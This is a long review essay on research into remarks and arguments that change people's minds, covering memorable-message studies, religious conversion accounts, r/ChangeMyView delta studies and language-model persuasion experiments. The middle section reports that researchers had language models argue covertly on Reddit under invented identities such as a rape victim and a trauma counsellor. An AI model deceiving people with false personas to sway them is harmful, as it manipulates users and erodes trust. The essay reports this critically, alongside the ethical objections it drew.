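When Sabien posted his form, communication researchers had spent nearly forty years asking people which words had shaped their lives. Mark Knapp, Cynthia Stohl and Kathleen Reardon started this work in 1981 with an article on "memorable messages", which are remarks that people remember for a long time and see as a major influence on the course of their lives. Psychologists of religion had been collecting similar accounts since the 1890s, but they asked what had changed a person, whether or not it was words.

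### How researchers collect memorable messages

Most studies of memorable messages follow the same steps:

1. The researcher explains what a memorable message is, usually with an example or two, and asks for one on a particular topic, such as work, food or ageing.
2. The participant writes the message down, word for word if possible.
3. The participant answers questions about who said it, how they knew the speaker, when and where they heard it, and whether it was positive or negative. Some researchers also ask why it stuck.
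4. The researcher groups similar messages into categories. Two people then sort the messages into those categories separately, and the researcher calculates how far they agree.

Densmore and Barone (2024), in *You Don't Have to do Anything to Deserve Food*, asked 147 students in the American Midwest to recall a message about food from a parent or guardian. One student couldn't think of anything, and seven gave messages about something else. The researchers each drew up themes for the remaining messages, then compared them and settled on six. The most common theme, with 43 messages, was that food is fuel for the body. When the researchers sorted the messages separately, their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

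Knapp, Stohl and Reardon had also coded the structure and form of each message and the circumstances in which the person heard it. *Memorable Political Messages*, a doctoral dissertation (Shulman, 2011), reports that most of their messages were short rules telling the hearer what to do. The speaker was usually an older person or someone in authority, talking face to face. Densmore and Barone add that over 80% of the hearers were under 21 at the time. Three months later, the researchers asked the same people again, and all of them repeated their message with almost no mistakes.

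Unlike Cherniak's Riddle, a rule of conduct affects someone gradually. A girl whose grandfather tells her to finish whatever she starts may think of his advice hundreds of times over the next thirty years, and any influence it has builds up over those occasions. Each time she follows the rule she also rehearses it, so people are more likely to remember advice they took than advice they ignored, even if they would have behaved much the same without it.

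In 1986, Stohl asked the staff of a small company what they remembered hearing in their first days there. All of them recalled a message that had served as a guide to how to behave in the office. This is unsurprising, because most people can think of something a colleague told them in their first week. Fewer people recall a message on other topics. Shulman cites a 2001 study in which 7% of participants had no memorable message to report, and a 2009 study of messages about breast cancer in which 40% had none.

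The speaker also varies with the topic. The 239 students in *Memorable messages in anticipatory socialization* had heard their messages about careers mostly at home, most notably from their fathers. Messages about food came from mothers in 60% of cases, though Densmore and Barone had asked only about parents and guardians. In the study of breast cancer, 36% of the messages came from the media. Older people give most of the advice that children hear, which may explain the older speakers in the 1981 findings better than any special power of older people does.

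In the breast cancer study, which had 359 participants, only remembered messages from medical professionals were associated with appropriate steps to detect the disease. The advice may well have prompted those steps, but people who often see doctors also have more chances to hear such advice and to get a check-up. Another team collected more than 900 messages about work and family. Men and women recalled similar messages about the importance of each, but only women recalled advice to choose a job that would fit around having children. The men may never have heard that advice, or may have had less reason to remember it.

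### What students remembered about politics

In her own study, Shulman asked 191 communication students, about 20 years old on average, for the message that came to mind when they thought about politics. It could come from someone they knew or from the mass media. Only two students said they had none, and four gave answers too hard to decipher. The students had first heard their messages about four years earlier on average, and 15% of the messages went back more than ten years.

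The most common answer, from 45 students, was one of Barack Obama's campaign slogans. Others remembered famous speeches, or a parent's description of what Democrats and Republicans are like. To check whether other people would group the messages as she had, Shulman copied 51 of them onto cards and had another 86 students sort them into piles. For each pair of messages, she counted how often students had put them in different piles. A computer program then arranged the messages so that the pairs separated most often were furthest apart, and she based a new set of categories on the resulting clusters. These largely matched her original categories.

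About 15% of the answers concerned an event or experience, such as attending a rally or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Shulman had asked for a message, and she wondered whether some of these answers should count as messages. If people name events even when asked for a message, a more open question would presumably produce many more answers of this kind.

Four to six weeks later, she asked the first 85 participants the same question again. Of the 71 who replied, 65 named the same source and could at least paraphrase the same message. They had therefore probably not just given the first answer that came to mind, although some may have remembered the survey better than the original occasion. Remembering a message consistently is still only weak evidence that the message changed anything.

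The students had more trouble saying who had spoken to them. About 55 named a parent or a friend as the source. Shulman also asked whether they knew the source personally, had talked with them about other things, would be recognised by them in the street, and had been the person the message was meant for. Only 27 students answered yes to all four questions. They had trouble partly because it isn't obvious who the source is when a friend repeats something Obama said.

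Shulman then tested whether the messages were related to the students' political engagement, which she measured with a five-question knowledge test, a list of 13 activities such as voting, and questions about their interest in politics. She found almost no relationship between how positive a message was and how engaged the student was (the correlations ran from −0.09 to 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match), although she had predicted that students with positive messages would be more engaged. When she also considered the speaker's credibility, students who recalled a negative message from a source they didn't find credible had the highest average engagement, at 10.9 on a combined scale, and those who recalled a negative message from a highly credible source had the lowest, at 6.8.

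Only 30 students had reported a negative message, and Shulman divided them into three groups by credibility, so the averages are very uncertain. She also pointed out that her design couldn't show cause and effect. Students who already cared about politics may have been quicker to find negative speakers unconvincing. The study therefore can't establish that cynicism from a trusted person puts people off politics, or that cynicism from someone they find unconvincing draws them into it.

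A more basic problem is that the questionnaire's instructions gave the students the idea that the messages had influenced them. Before they answered, Shulman told them that remembering such messages "affects your behavior, your attitudes", and that the message they chose should have served as a guide to how they thought about politics. She didn't ask what they had believed before they heard it, or what they did differently afterwards.

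Shulman recognised a version of this problem in the definition. If a remark counts as a memorable message only when it has influenced someone, no study of memorable messages can find that they have no influence. Reviewers of three decades of this research called it largely descriptive and short of theory. A useful theory would predict which remarks people will remember. To test one, a researcher could record what new employees hear in their first week, predict which remarks they will still mention a year later, and then ask them. The record would include similar remarks that the employees forgot, which are missing when a study starts from remembered ones.

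### Remembered messages that hurt

Knapp and his colleagues found in 1981 that most of the messages people report are kind or useful, and 115 of Shulman's 191 students called their message positive. The 30 negative messages aren't a good guide to how often remembered remarks hurt people, because a student who remembers hearing that all politicians are corrupt may not have minded.

Densmore and Barone note that recent work on sensitive topics such as weight has called into question whether memorable messages help people make decisions, as researchers often assumed. The bibliography of *Extending the Roots of Memorable Messages* (2022), a review of the field, lists studies of remembered remarks about sexual health, mental illness and women's bodies, and one of hate messages. A 2018 study of college women takes its title from a remark about weight, "It's better to be depressed skinny than happy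 fat".

Like the good advice in the 1981 study, that remark is a short, memorable instruction about what to want. Most people would probably dismiss it. Any harm would probably be to someone who adopts it as a rule and lives by it for years. Densmore and Barone looked for roughly this kind of harm by measuring their students' self-esteem, and found no significant relationship between it and the food messages the students recalled. But most of those messages were about ordinary matters such as fuel and portion sizes, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of crueller ones.

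None of these studies gives a good estimate of how common harmful messages are. Researchers who study hurtful remarks generally ask participants to recall one, so everyone in the sample has one to report. Bippus and Young surveyed 217 people about hurtful messages they had received from friends, partners and others. The participants' judgements of what a message meant for them, and of how they could deal with it, predicted how much it had hurt. This fits the view that the hurt depends largely on how the hearer interprets the message. But the same pattern would appear if people who are still hurt judge the remark more harshly in retrospect.

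The 2019 commenter on LessWrong thought outsiders would often see nothing special in a sentence that had changed somebody's mind. A study of romantic couples, *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Hurtful Messages* (2014), came close to testing this for painful remarks. Each partner described an occasion when the other had said something hurtful, and trained judges rated how hurtful the messages were. Messages they rated as more hurtful had also hurt the recipients more. So outsiders can recognise some of what makes a remark painful, at least when they read the victim's description.

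People may also remember criticism longer than praise. In *Mixed Messages*, an experiment on emotional support, people remembered a smaller share of the positive statements after three days, but about the same share of the negative ones. Yet surveys of memorable messages find mostly positive ones, which may be due to the wording of the question. Someone asked for a message that has guided them will probably think of good advice first, and may not think a hurtful remark they still remember answers the question.

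A personal blog suggests what such surveys could miss. In *Sentences That Changed My Life*, No Magic Pill describes being a loud and cocky child until an older pupil pointed at them beside the lockers and said, with a snicker, that they were the coolest kid ever. By the next lesson, they had gone quiet. The blogger believes the remark made them more modest but hurt their friendships and love life for years. The words were literally a compliment, but the tone and setting made them an insult. The blogger's father once explained that professional investors would already have acted on any tip about a share. The blogger credits this explanation with keeping them out of bad investments, but suspects it also ended their interest in starting a business. Both effects would be hard to record in a survey question about whether the father's message was positive or negative.

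### Starbuck's questionnaires on conversion

The American psychologist Edwin Starbuck wanted to know what leads people to sudden religious conversion, a broader question than the memorable-message researchers asked. For *The Psychology of Religion* (1899), he collected written accounts from people who believed they had been through a real turning point, and questioned some of them in person. His eleven groups of questions covered topics such as childhood temptations, the motives for seeking a better life, how relief came, and any relapses. He mentioned particular words only in the tenth group, where he asked which "texts, hymns, sermons, deaths, places and objects" went with the person's deepest impressions.

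He ended up with 192 usable accounts, 120 from women and 72 from men. Almost all the writers were Protestant, and most were American. He copied each life along a row of an enormous ruled chart, placing similar facts in the same column. He kept starting new columns and merging old ones until he had about fifty.

From these charts, he sorted the forces behind conversion into eight groups. Five were inner motives: fear of death or hell, other self-interest, concern for others, a moral ideal, and remorse. Three were outside influences: teaching, the example of other people, and urging or social pressure. Teaching made up only 10% of the forces people mentioned. Inner motives outnumbered outside influences by about three to two, which would put example, urging and social pressure together at roughly 30%. About a fifth of the conversions happened without any immediate outside influence.

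This is probably the closest the older research comes to measuring how often people credited a change to words rather than to events or gradual growth, but it isn't a count of sentences. Starbuck put a mother's explanation of salvation under teaching, a teacher's pleading word and emotional sermons under social pressure, and the case of a girl terrified by a revival preacher's descriptions of hell under fear. So the share of conversions in which somebody's words played a part must be well above 10%, though the share that people traced to one particular sentence could be tiny.

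In some cases, the words hardly seem to have mattered. A sixteen-year-old girl wrote that the sermon moved her, the people sang, and she was kneeling at the altar rail before she realised what had happened. She never knew what anyone had said to her. A man who had gone forward at fifty attributed it to the buoyancy of the atmosphere, and thought he could have done the same every week without any change in his character.

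The ages at which people convert are further evidence that the preacher's words don't fully explain conversions. Starbuck gathered the ages of 1,265 converts, many from the records of a Methodist seminary and others from soldiers whom he and their officers questioned tent by tent. Conversions began at seven or eight, were most frequent at around sixteen, and were rare after thirty. Some of the later decline is inevitable, since people who had already converted couldn't have another first conversion. But everyone in a church hears the same sermon, so if adolescents respond far more often than adults, much of the explanation must lie in the hearers.

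Starbuck also compared conversions at revivals, where preachers worked hardest on their audience, with conversions elsewhere. Among people who named a sense of sin as a motive, the average age of conversion was 14.1 at revivals and 15 elsewhere. He concluded that revivals hasten changes that would probably have come anyway. This is the pre-emption problem again, because a convert who would have changed at fifteen without the sermon might reasonably remember it as the cause, even though it made only about a year's difference. But people who went to revivals may already have been closer to converting, since nobody assigned them at random.

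William James used Starbuck's questionnaires dozens of times in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). In his lecture on conversion, James described people whose motives ripen in silence until a violent emotion such as fear, guilt or love suddenly rearranges their minds. He also suggested that ordinary converts owed the form of their experience to suggestion and imitation, and would have undergone essentially the same change in another faith or country. On this view, a teenager can learn from her church's words what a conversion looks like but convert for other reasons.

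Starbuck's 192 accounts are poor evidence about harm. He left out people who gave in to intense pressure and rebelled against it immediately afterwards, and discussed them in a separate chapter. He also found that people who were well disposed towards the study of religion were more willing to reply.

### Interviews about sudden transformation

Almost a century later, William Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, became interested in sudden changes, religious or not. Peat (2022) reports in *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind* that Miller had always loved Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* and wondered whether anyone in real life changes overnight as Scrooge does. He and his colleague Janet C'de Baca called such an event a quantum change. They found participants by asking in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation. Guilford Press, which published their book,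 describes a deluge of responses.

For *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca (2001) interviewed 55 people, for hours at a time, about sudden changes in their lives. The changes had happened eleven years earlier on average, yet many participants still remembered the exact date and time. More than four in five said that the change had completely surprised them. Some described a sudden insight that grew out of their earlier life, and others felt that something greater than themselves had acted on them. According to Medical Xpress (2022), about half had been in one of the worst situations of their lives, and most had told almost nobody about the experience.

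*Quantum Change* doesn't say how many of the 55 changed because of something another person said, and its definition would make such a count misleading. Miller and C'de Baca excluded any change that is a normal consequence of an outside event. A smoker who quits because a doctor showed him a shadow on his lung has an ordinary reason to change, so he wouldn't qualify, even if he quit suddenly. The definition therefore leaves out many cases in which a sentence changes someone by telling them something important.

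Some of the stories still involve words. One woman in her forties saw a newspaper advertisement for a group called Neurotics Anonymous, went to a meeting, and was so happy that she wanted to tell the whole world. Another woman, an alcoholic, heard a voice say she didn't have to do that any more and that it would always be with her. She knew at once that she could give up drinking, and said she stopped that day and never wanted a drink again. Her mother, also an alcoholic, had been through many treatment centres without success.

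The woman who stopped drinking comes closer than almost anyone else in this research to having one sentence change her life, but nobody had spoken to her, so her story wouldn't have belonged in Sabien's collection. The words are unremarkable, and a counsellor could easily have said something similar to her mother. They probably affected the daughter so strongly because of her own state of mind. Miller wrote in Spirituality & Health (2012) that after fifteen years of research there was still no satisfactory answer to why these changes happen to some people and not to others.

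Miller, in *Featured Research*, adds that none of the participants claimed to have brought about the change themselves. They usually felt as if something outside them had acted on them. People who say that a remark changed them often describe it similarly, saying that it struck them and left them no choice. But Miller's participants could have this feeling when nobody had said anything, so having it after a conversation isn't good evidence that the other person's words caused the change.

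Nearly all the participants considered the change good for them, which isn't surprising because the researchers had advertised for transformations. A few had mixed feelings. One woman began to sense the presence of evil, which she had previously thought was only a matter of perception. She became ashamed of living with her boyfriend, and she was sad, perhaps still at the time of the interview, about the years she had wasted and the people she had misled. The experience harmed her in the sense that it caused her distress. Whether it also harmed her by giving her a false belief depends on whether she was right about evil, which no interview could settle.

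## Reasons people give at the moment they change their minds

The people in *Quantum Change* were looking back over many years, long enough to embellish a story a good deal. Other people wrote their accounts within hours, or even minutes, of changing their minds. They had little time to forget anything, and the words that persuaded them are often still on the screen, so a researcher can read exactly what they read. But someone who changed their mind ten minutes ago can't yet know whether the change will last.

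### How a delta works

Many of these fresh accounts come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that opened in January 2013 and had over three million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). A poster states an opinion they hold but accept may be flawed, and gives their reasons in at least 500 characters. Every direct reply from other users must challenge some part of the opinion, and the poster must respond.

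When a comment changes somebody's view, even partly, they reply with a delta, the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics. Tan, Niculae and colleagues report in *Winning Arguments* (2016) that the rules also require "an explanation as to why and how" the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a table of who has earned the most. The explanation presumably discourages people from giving deltas out of politeness and helps other readers see which part of a long comment worked.

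A delta can mark a small concession. In a discussion of obesity that The Next Web (2019) quotes, the poster gave a delta for the point that an obese person with identifiable medical problems would probably go to hospital, but added that this answered only "a small part of what I've been thinking".

A poster can also give deltas to several people for one change of mind. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) describes a poster who thought the law shouldn't treat massive companies and local businesses alike, and who gave three deltas. One commenter had said that large and small businesses would be hard to define, another that the law already treated them differently, and a third that the proposal would probably hurt the people it was meant to help. This poster would have had trouble choosing which remark to enter in Sabien's form. Tan and colleagues found that posters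 who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average.

### Comments that earn a delta

Tan and colleagues analysed about 20,000 discussions from roughly the forum's first two and a half years. Even on a forum for people who invite disagreement, most posters didn't change their minds. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, about 70% gave no delta.

When ten or more people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely as the tenth to change the poster's mind. Newcomers to the forum also did better when they replied early, so the advantage isn't just due to experts arriving first. Challengers who had a few exchanges with the poster were more likely to earn a delta, but after five rounds the chance was close to zero. Posters changed their minds more often when more people challenged them. This apparently wasn't because of the number of challengers alone, since one challenger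 did better than several within a single line of argument.

Tan and colleagues studied wording by pairing each successful argument with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that used similar words. In one pair, both commenters opposed letting drivers choose their own speed. The first asked who would decide what counted as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The second, who got the delta, asked the poster to imagine driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely time to react.

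Across thousands of pairs, the successful arguments were longer, linked to sources more often and used calmer language. They also shared fewer content words with the original post, perhaps because they raised points the poster hadn't considered. But length alone predicted the winner in 60% of pairs, and measuring the overlap in wording raised this only to about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of what decides a delta evidently lies outside the comment's style. People also did no better than chance when Tan and colleagues showed them two original posts and asked which author would turn out to be persuadable.

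Na and DeDeo looked instead at the kind of argument, using 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies. A computer program sorted about 1,500 words and phrases into six groups based on which ones tend to occur together. The researchers named each group after the kind of argument it seemed to represent, then checked how often comments dominated by each kind earned a delta.

| Kind of argument | Typical phrases | Chance of a delta, compared with average |
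|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | "mainly because", "certain contexts" | +23.0% |
| Personal experience | "seemed like", "never felt" | +19.7% |
| Probability | "more likely", "average person" | +15.4% |
| Definitions | "defined as", "distinction between" | −18.5% |
| Relevance | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | −19.4% |
| Deduction | "can't prove", "objectively true" | −20.2% |

Na and DeDeo say in summary that personal experience did best and arguments about relevance did worst. In their overall figures, causes and examples did slightly better than personal experience, and deduction did slightly worse than relevance, but the gap between the top three and the bottom three is much larger than the gaps within each group. Telling a poster that their point is irrelevant, or that they can't prove it, seems a poor way to change their mind.

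These percentages are relative to a low success rate. Only about 1.35% of comments earn a delta, so the best kind of argument succeeds about 1.7% of the time and the worst about 1.1%. Among users with at least twenty comments, those who preferred impersonal, concrete arguments did 32% better than average, and those who preferred personal, abstract ones did 28% worse. Sabien's own forum, LessWrong, has no deltas, but its readers also gave more votes to personal comments, even in discussions of physics and AI.

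Neither study analysed the explanations that come with deltas. Both treated the delta as a sign that a comment had persuaded someone and then examined the comment, so their findings show which comments people credit. A poster who reads thirty replies may be moved by all of them together and give the delta to the one that made the case best. Tan and colleagues say they don't claim that any of their findings are causal.

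There is some evidence that people don't give deltas only out of politeness, since deltas are associated with some changes in later behavior. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, compared about 13,900 people who had given a delta on a social or political question with about 15,000 who had posted without giving one. They recorded which of 51 political forums on Reddit each person commented in during the year before the post and the year after. For a handful of those forums, people who had given a delta were more or less likely to join or leave. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Someone who was already drifting away from Trump might also have been readier to give a delta, so the comment that earned the delta may not have caused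 the departure.

### The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich had language models argue on r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone there. The team asked to remain anonymous, and described the work in a short summary called *Can AI Change Your View?*. They first excluded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, and then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

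- **Generic.** The models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, as guessed by another model from the poster's last hundred posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** The team used a model that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software generated sixteen draft replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments to make sure nothing harmful was posted.

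The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped the ones that authors or moderators later deleted, which left 478. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and community-aligned ones 9%. Direct replies from ordinary users earned a delta 3% of the time. The personalised comments ranked in the 99th percentile when compared with individual users who commented regularly.

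Personal details seem to have added almost nothing. With so few posts in each condition, the true rate for personalised comments could be anywhere from 13% to 25%, so a one-point difference is no evidence of an advantage. This is weak evidence against the idea that comments tailored to one person are far more persuasive than generic ones. But guessing someone's age and politics is a crude form of personalisation, and even the generic comments answered reasons that the poster had just explained at length.

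The comparison with human users is less secure than it looks, because the team randomised posts among three kinds of machine comment, not between machines and people. Each machine comment was the best of sixteen drafts. The comments were also posted early, which Tan and colleagues had found to be a great advantage, although *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the results held up after allowing for timing. The team also left out more than half of the posts. If people who leave their posts up give deltas more readily, this exclusion would make the models look more persuasive than they were.

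The models also wrote under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used another language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources. Earlier studies of human arguments on the forum found that most comments made no appeal to authority of any kind. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the models with people in the same discussions. The release also doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so outsiders can't tell whether the personalised comments contained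 more lies than the generic ones.

A false first-person account can change someone's mind, and that person can then accurately report what convinced them. For example, a poster who gave a delta to the supposed trauma counsellor might have sincerely explained that the counsellor's experience convinced them, even though that experience never happened.

The summary also reports that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit's software and staff were harder to fool than its users. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

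#### The objections and what became of the study

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

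The moderators didn't accept this. They had helped other researchers who asked first, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, though it also can't show whether a real poster would have given a delta. The moderators further objected that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without going back to it. (The AI Incident Database reproduces this part of their announcement.)

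Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, thought it had harmed the forum, because people who can't be sure they are talking to a person may stop taking part in good faith.

The university at first defended the project. Retraction Watch quotes its reply to the moderators, which said that the risks, including trauma, were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. The university also gave the principal investigator a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a spokesperson said that the ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but that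 its advice wasn't legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised again and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

Only a short summary of the results and an archive of the comments remain. The summary reports deltas and Reddit popularity points, neither of which would reveal distress. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that language models can win arguments with strangers, but almost none about whether the models can hurt those people.

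### An experiment on conspiracy theories that also asked why

In an experiment, unlike on a forum, researchers can remove one element of a message and see whether it still changes people's minds. They can also ask participants what they think changed their minds.

People seem to have some idea of whether they have changed their minds. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 people rate true and false political statements on a five-point scale. The participants then read either three other people's responses, or two people's responses and an accurate message that a language model had tailored to them. Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the model's message and 0.10 without it. Participants who had read the model's messages were also more likely to say afterwards that they had changed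 their minds about a statement. However, this shows only that the ratings and self-reports agree at the group level, and a person who reports a change hasn't necessarily explained what caused it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) measured how much people's beliefs changed and asked them why. They wanted to explain their 2024 finding that conversations with a language model weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effects in the 2024 experiments were unusually large for this kind of research, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread), even though psychologists had often assumed that believers don't respond much to evidence. The effect was still there two months later.

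The new experiments followed the same steps as the old ones:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory that they find credible and explains what led them to believe it.
2. A language model condenses this into one statement, and the participant rates how likely it is to be true, from 0 to 100.
3. The participant talks with a language model, which argues against the theory using facts that answer the participant's own reasons.
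4. The participant rates the statement again.

Costello and colleagues kept only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or above. That left 2,193 American adults, 1,290 in the first study and 903 in the second. Their initial ratings averaged about 81.

The 2024 result had several possible explanations. The facts might have persuaded participants, or participants might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed a patient and friendly conversation, or been worn down by long answers. The belief measure might also have exaggerated the change. Costello and colleagues therefore randomly assigned participants to versions of the conversation that each left out or changed one feature.

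| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| They told the model to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the model to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
| They warned participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
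| They left the participant's own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
| They took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| They barred the model from using facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second study** | |
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 14.6 |
| They replaced the dialogue with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| They had participants discuss something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

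In the first study, only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. The model still told participants that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and feelings instead. It might ask a participant who doubted the official account of 11 September 2001 to think of the victims and the rescue workers. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about thirteen in the others. Brief conversations had half as many words as standard ones but two thirds as many factual claims, and they worked at least as well.

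Banning the model from using facts also stopped it from citing sources or pointing out contradictions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters most. The first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so a friendly tone or an air of neutrality might contribute two or three points undetected. Trust in AI does seem to contribute. When the researchers pooled the second study with the two experiments from 2024, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, though belief among those with little trust still fell by nearly eleven points compared with the control group.

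Belief fell by eleven points on average, but most people left the conversation still inclined to believe their theory. Of those who began above 50, the middle of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard dialogue in the first study and 23% in the second, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Belief fell by eight points on average even among people who had called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world.

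Of these conditions, the single message is the closest to a text that changes its reader's mind. Participants could read this static message but not reply to it, and it kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. But unlike Cherniak's Riddle, which is supposed to work without being tailored to the reader or offering evidence, the message answered reasons the reader had just typed in and worked by giving the reader a better view of the evidence. The same text would probably have much less effect on another believer.

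### What the persuaded participants credited

At the end of the first study, participants wrote a sentence or two about the model's comments. A language model sorted the answers into fifteen themes. Overwhelmingly, the 584 people whose rating had fallen credited facts, evidence and logic tailored to their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the model's expertise or trustworthiness. The other 474 complained of shallow answers and too little evidence, and some thought the model was biased.

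People said that facts had persuaded them, and when the researchers removed the facts, the persuasive effect fell by about two thirds. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who collects first-person accounts, because researchers rarely both ask people what changed their minds and test the answer by removing that cause.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Costello and colleagues asked the two groups different questions. They could easily have asked everyone both. Instead, the survey asked participants whose rating had fallen, even by a point, what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they had not found the comments persuasive. Even so, about 15% of those whose rating fell included a criticism, and 11% of the rest included some praise. Criticism was more common among those whose rating fell by 20 points or less (22%) than among those whose rating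 fell further (6%), which suggests that the answers partly reflect how convinced people were.

A second problem is that the analysis left out everyone in the condition without facts. Everyone whose explanation counted had just read many facts, so facts were the obvious thing to mention. People who changed their minds without reading any would have given the most revealing answers. If they had credited a story or the model's kindness, that would suggest that people can tell what moved them, but if they had also credited evidence, then people probably say "evidence" whatever changed their minds. Most people would also rather think of themselves as open to facts than as easily charmed, and only experiments on self-knowledge can show how much such preferences distort what they report.

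The importance of facts seems to conflict with what Na and DeDeo found on r/ChangeMyView, where personal experience earned more deltas than most kinds of argument. In the conspiracy experiment, conversations with more stories and examples did not produce larger changes. The difference in subject may partly explain this. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so a document or a measurement can count heavily against it, while many posts on the forum are about what is fair or how people should live. Priniski and Horne (2018), as summarised by Petruzzellis and colleagues, found that factual evidence helped to change minds on the forum in general but not on social and moral questions, even though people offered more of it on those questions. Another difference is that a language model has no personal experience to draw on, so its stories are about other people unless it lies, as the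 Zurich accounts did.

### Promises to behave better

In *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote and colleagues tested whether a conversation could change the behaviour of people who had posted insults, threats and other abuse on Reddit. The moderators of seven forums, including r/aww (for pictures of cute animals) and r/india, agreed to take part. When moderators or their software removed a comment and a separate program rated it as toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk with a chatbot about their online behaviour. Unlike most participants in persuasion experiments, these people received no payment.

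Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to talk to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a chatbot or to a control group that never heard from one. In the first wave, the chatbot began by asking why the person had written the comment. It then told stories, appealed to the forum's rules or explained what was wrong with the comment. Many people found it condescending, so in the second wave the researchers gave it a more casual tone and had it open with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of.

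About 9% of people accepted the invitation under the gentler approach, compared with 20% in the first wave. But the share of conversations in which people reflected on their own conduct rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Some people told the chatbot about loneliness, or about a childhood in which anyone who didn't push back lost. One found the talk cathartic and promised to try to spread less toxicity. Others asked for advice and thanked the chatbot for it. A reader of the 553 transcripts would probably conclude that the chatbot had helped many of these people.

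The researchers then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. They measured the average toxicity of the comments, the proportion that were toxic, and whether moderators removed any more of them. In the second wave they also checked whether Reddit had suspended the account. People who had talked with a chatbot didn't differ from the control group on any of these measures by more than chance could explain. People who had reflected on their behaviour didn't improve noticeably more than people who hadn't.

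Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have said what they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted to hear. They may have meant it and then failed to act on it. Or the people who had good conversations may have rarely posted abuse in the first place, which would leave little room for improvement. This last explanation has some support, because people with a worse record beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. The researchers could also have missed a small improvement, since they had divided 893 people among several versions of the chatbot and two control groups.

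The result doesn't contradict the conspiracy experiment, which measured belief in a statement rather than a habit. Many of the people who posted abuse already knew it was wrong, and some called their own comments "toxic", so they hardly needed a good argument to convince them. They needed to remember it was wrong the next time a stranger annoyed them, and nothing they told the chatbot could show whether they would.

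## Tests of whether people know what changed them

The people who promised a chatbot that they would behave better were making a prediction. An honest person can also be wrong about a past change in their own mind, despite having experienced it, because they may misremember what they used to think or misidentify what changed their mind. Experimenters can check for both errors. They can record people's opinions beforehand, and because they decide who is exposed to an influence, they can measure its effect without asking people what changed their minds.

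### Mistaken causes

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Poles, clamps and extension cords lay around the room, so people soon found a few solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords. Maier kept asking for another. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum, and catching it while holding the other.

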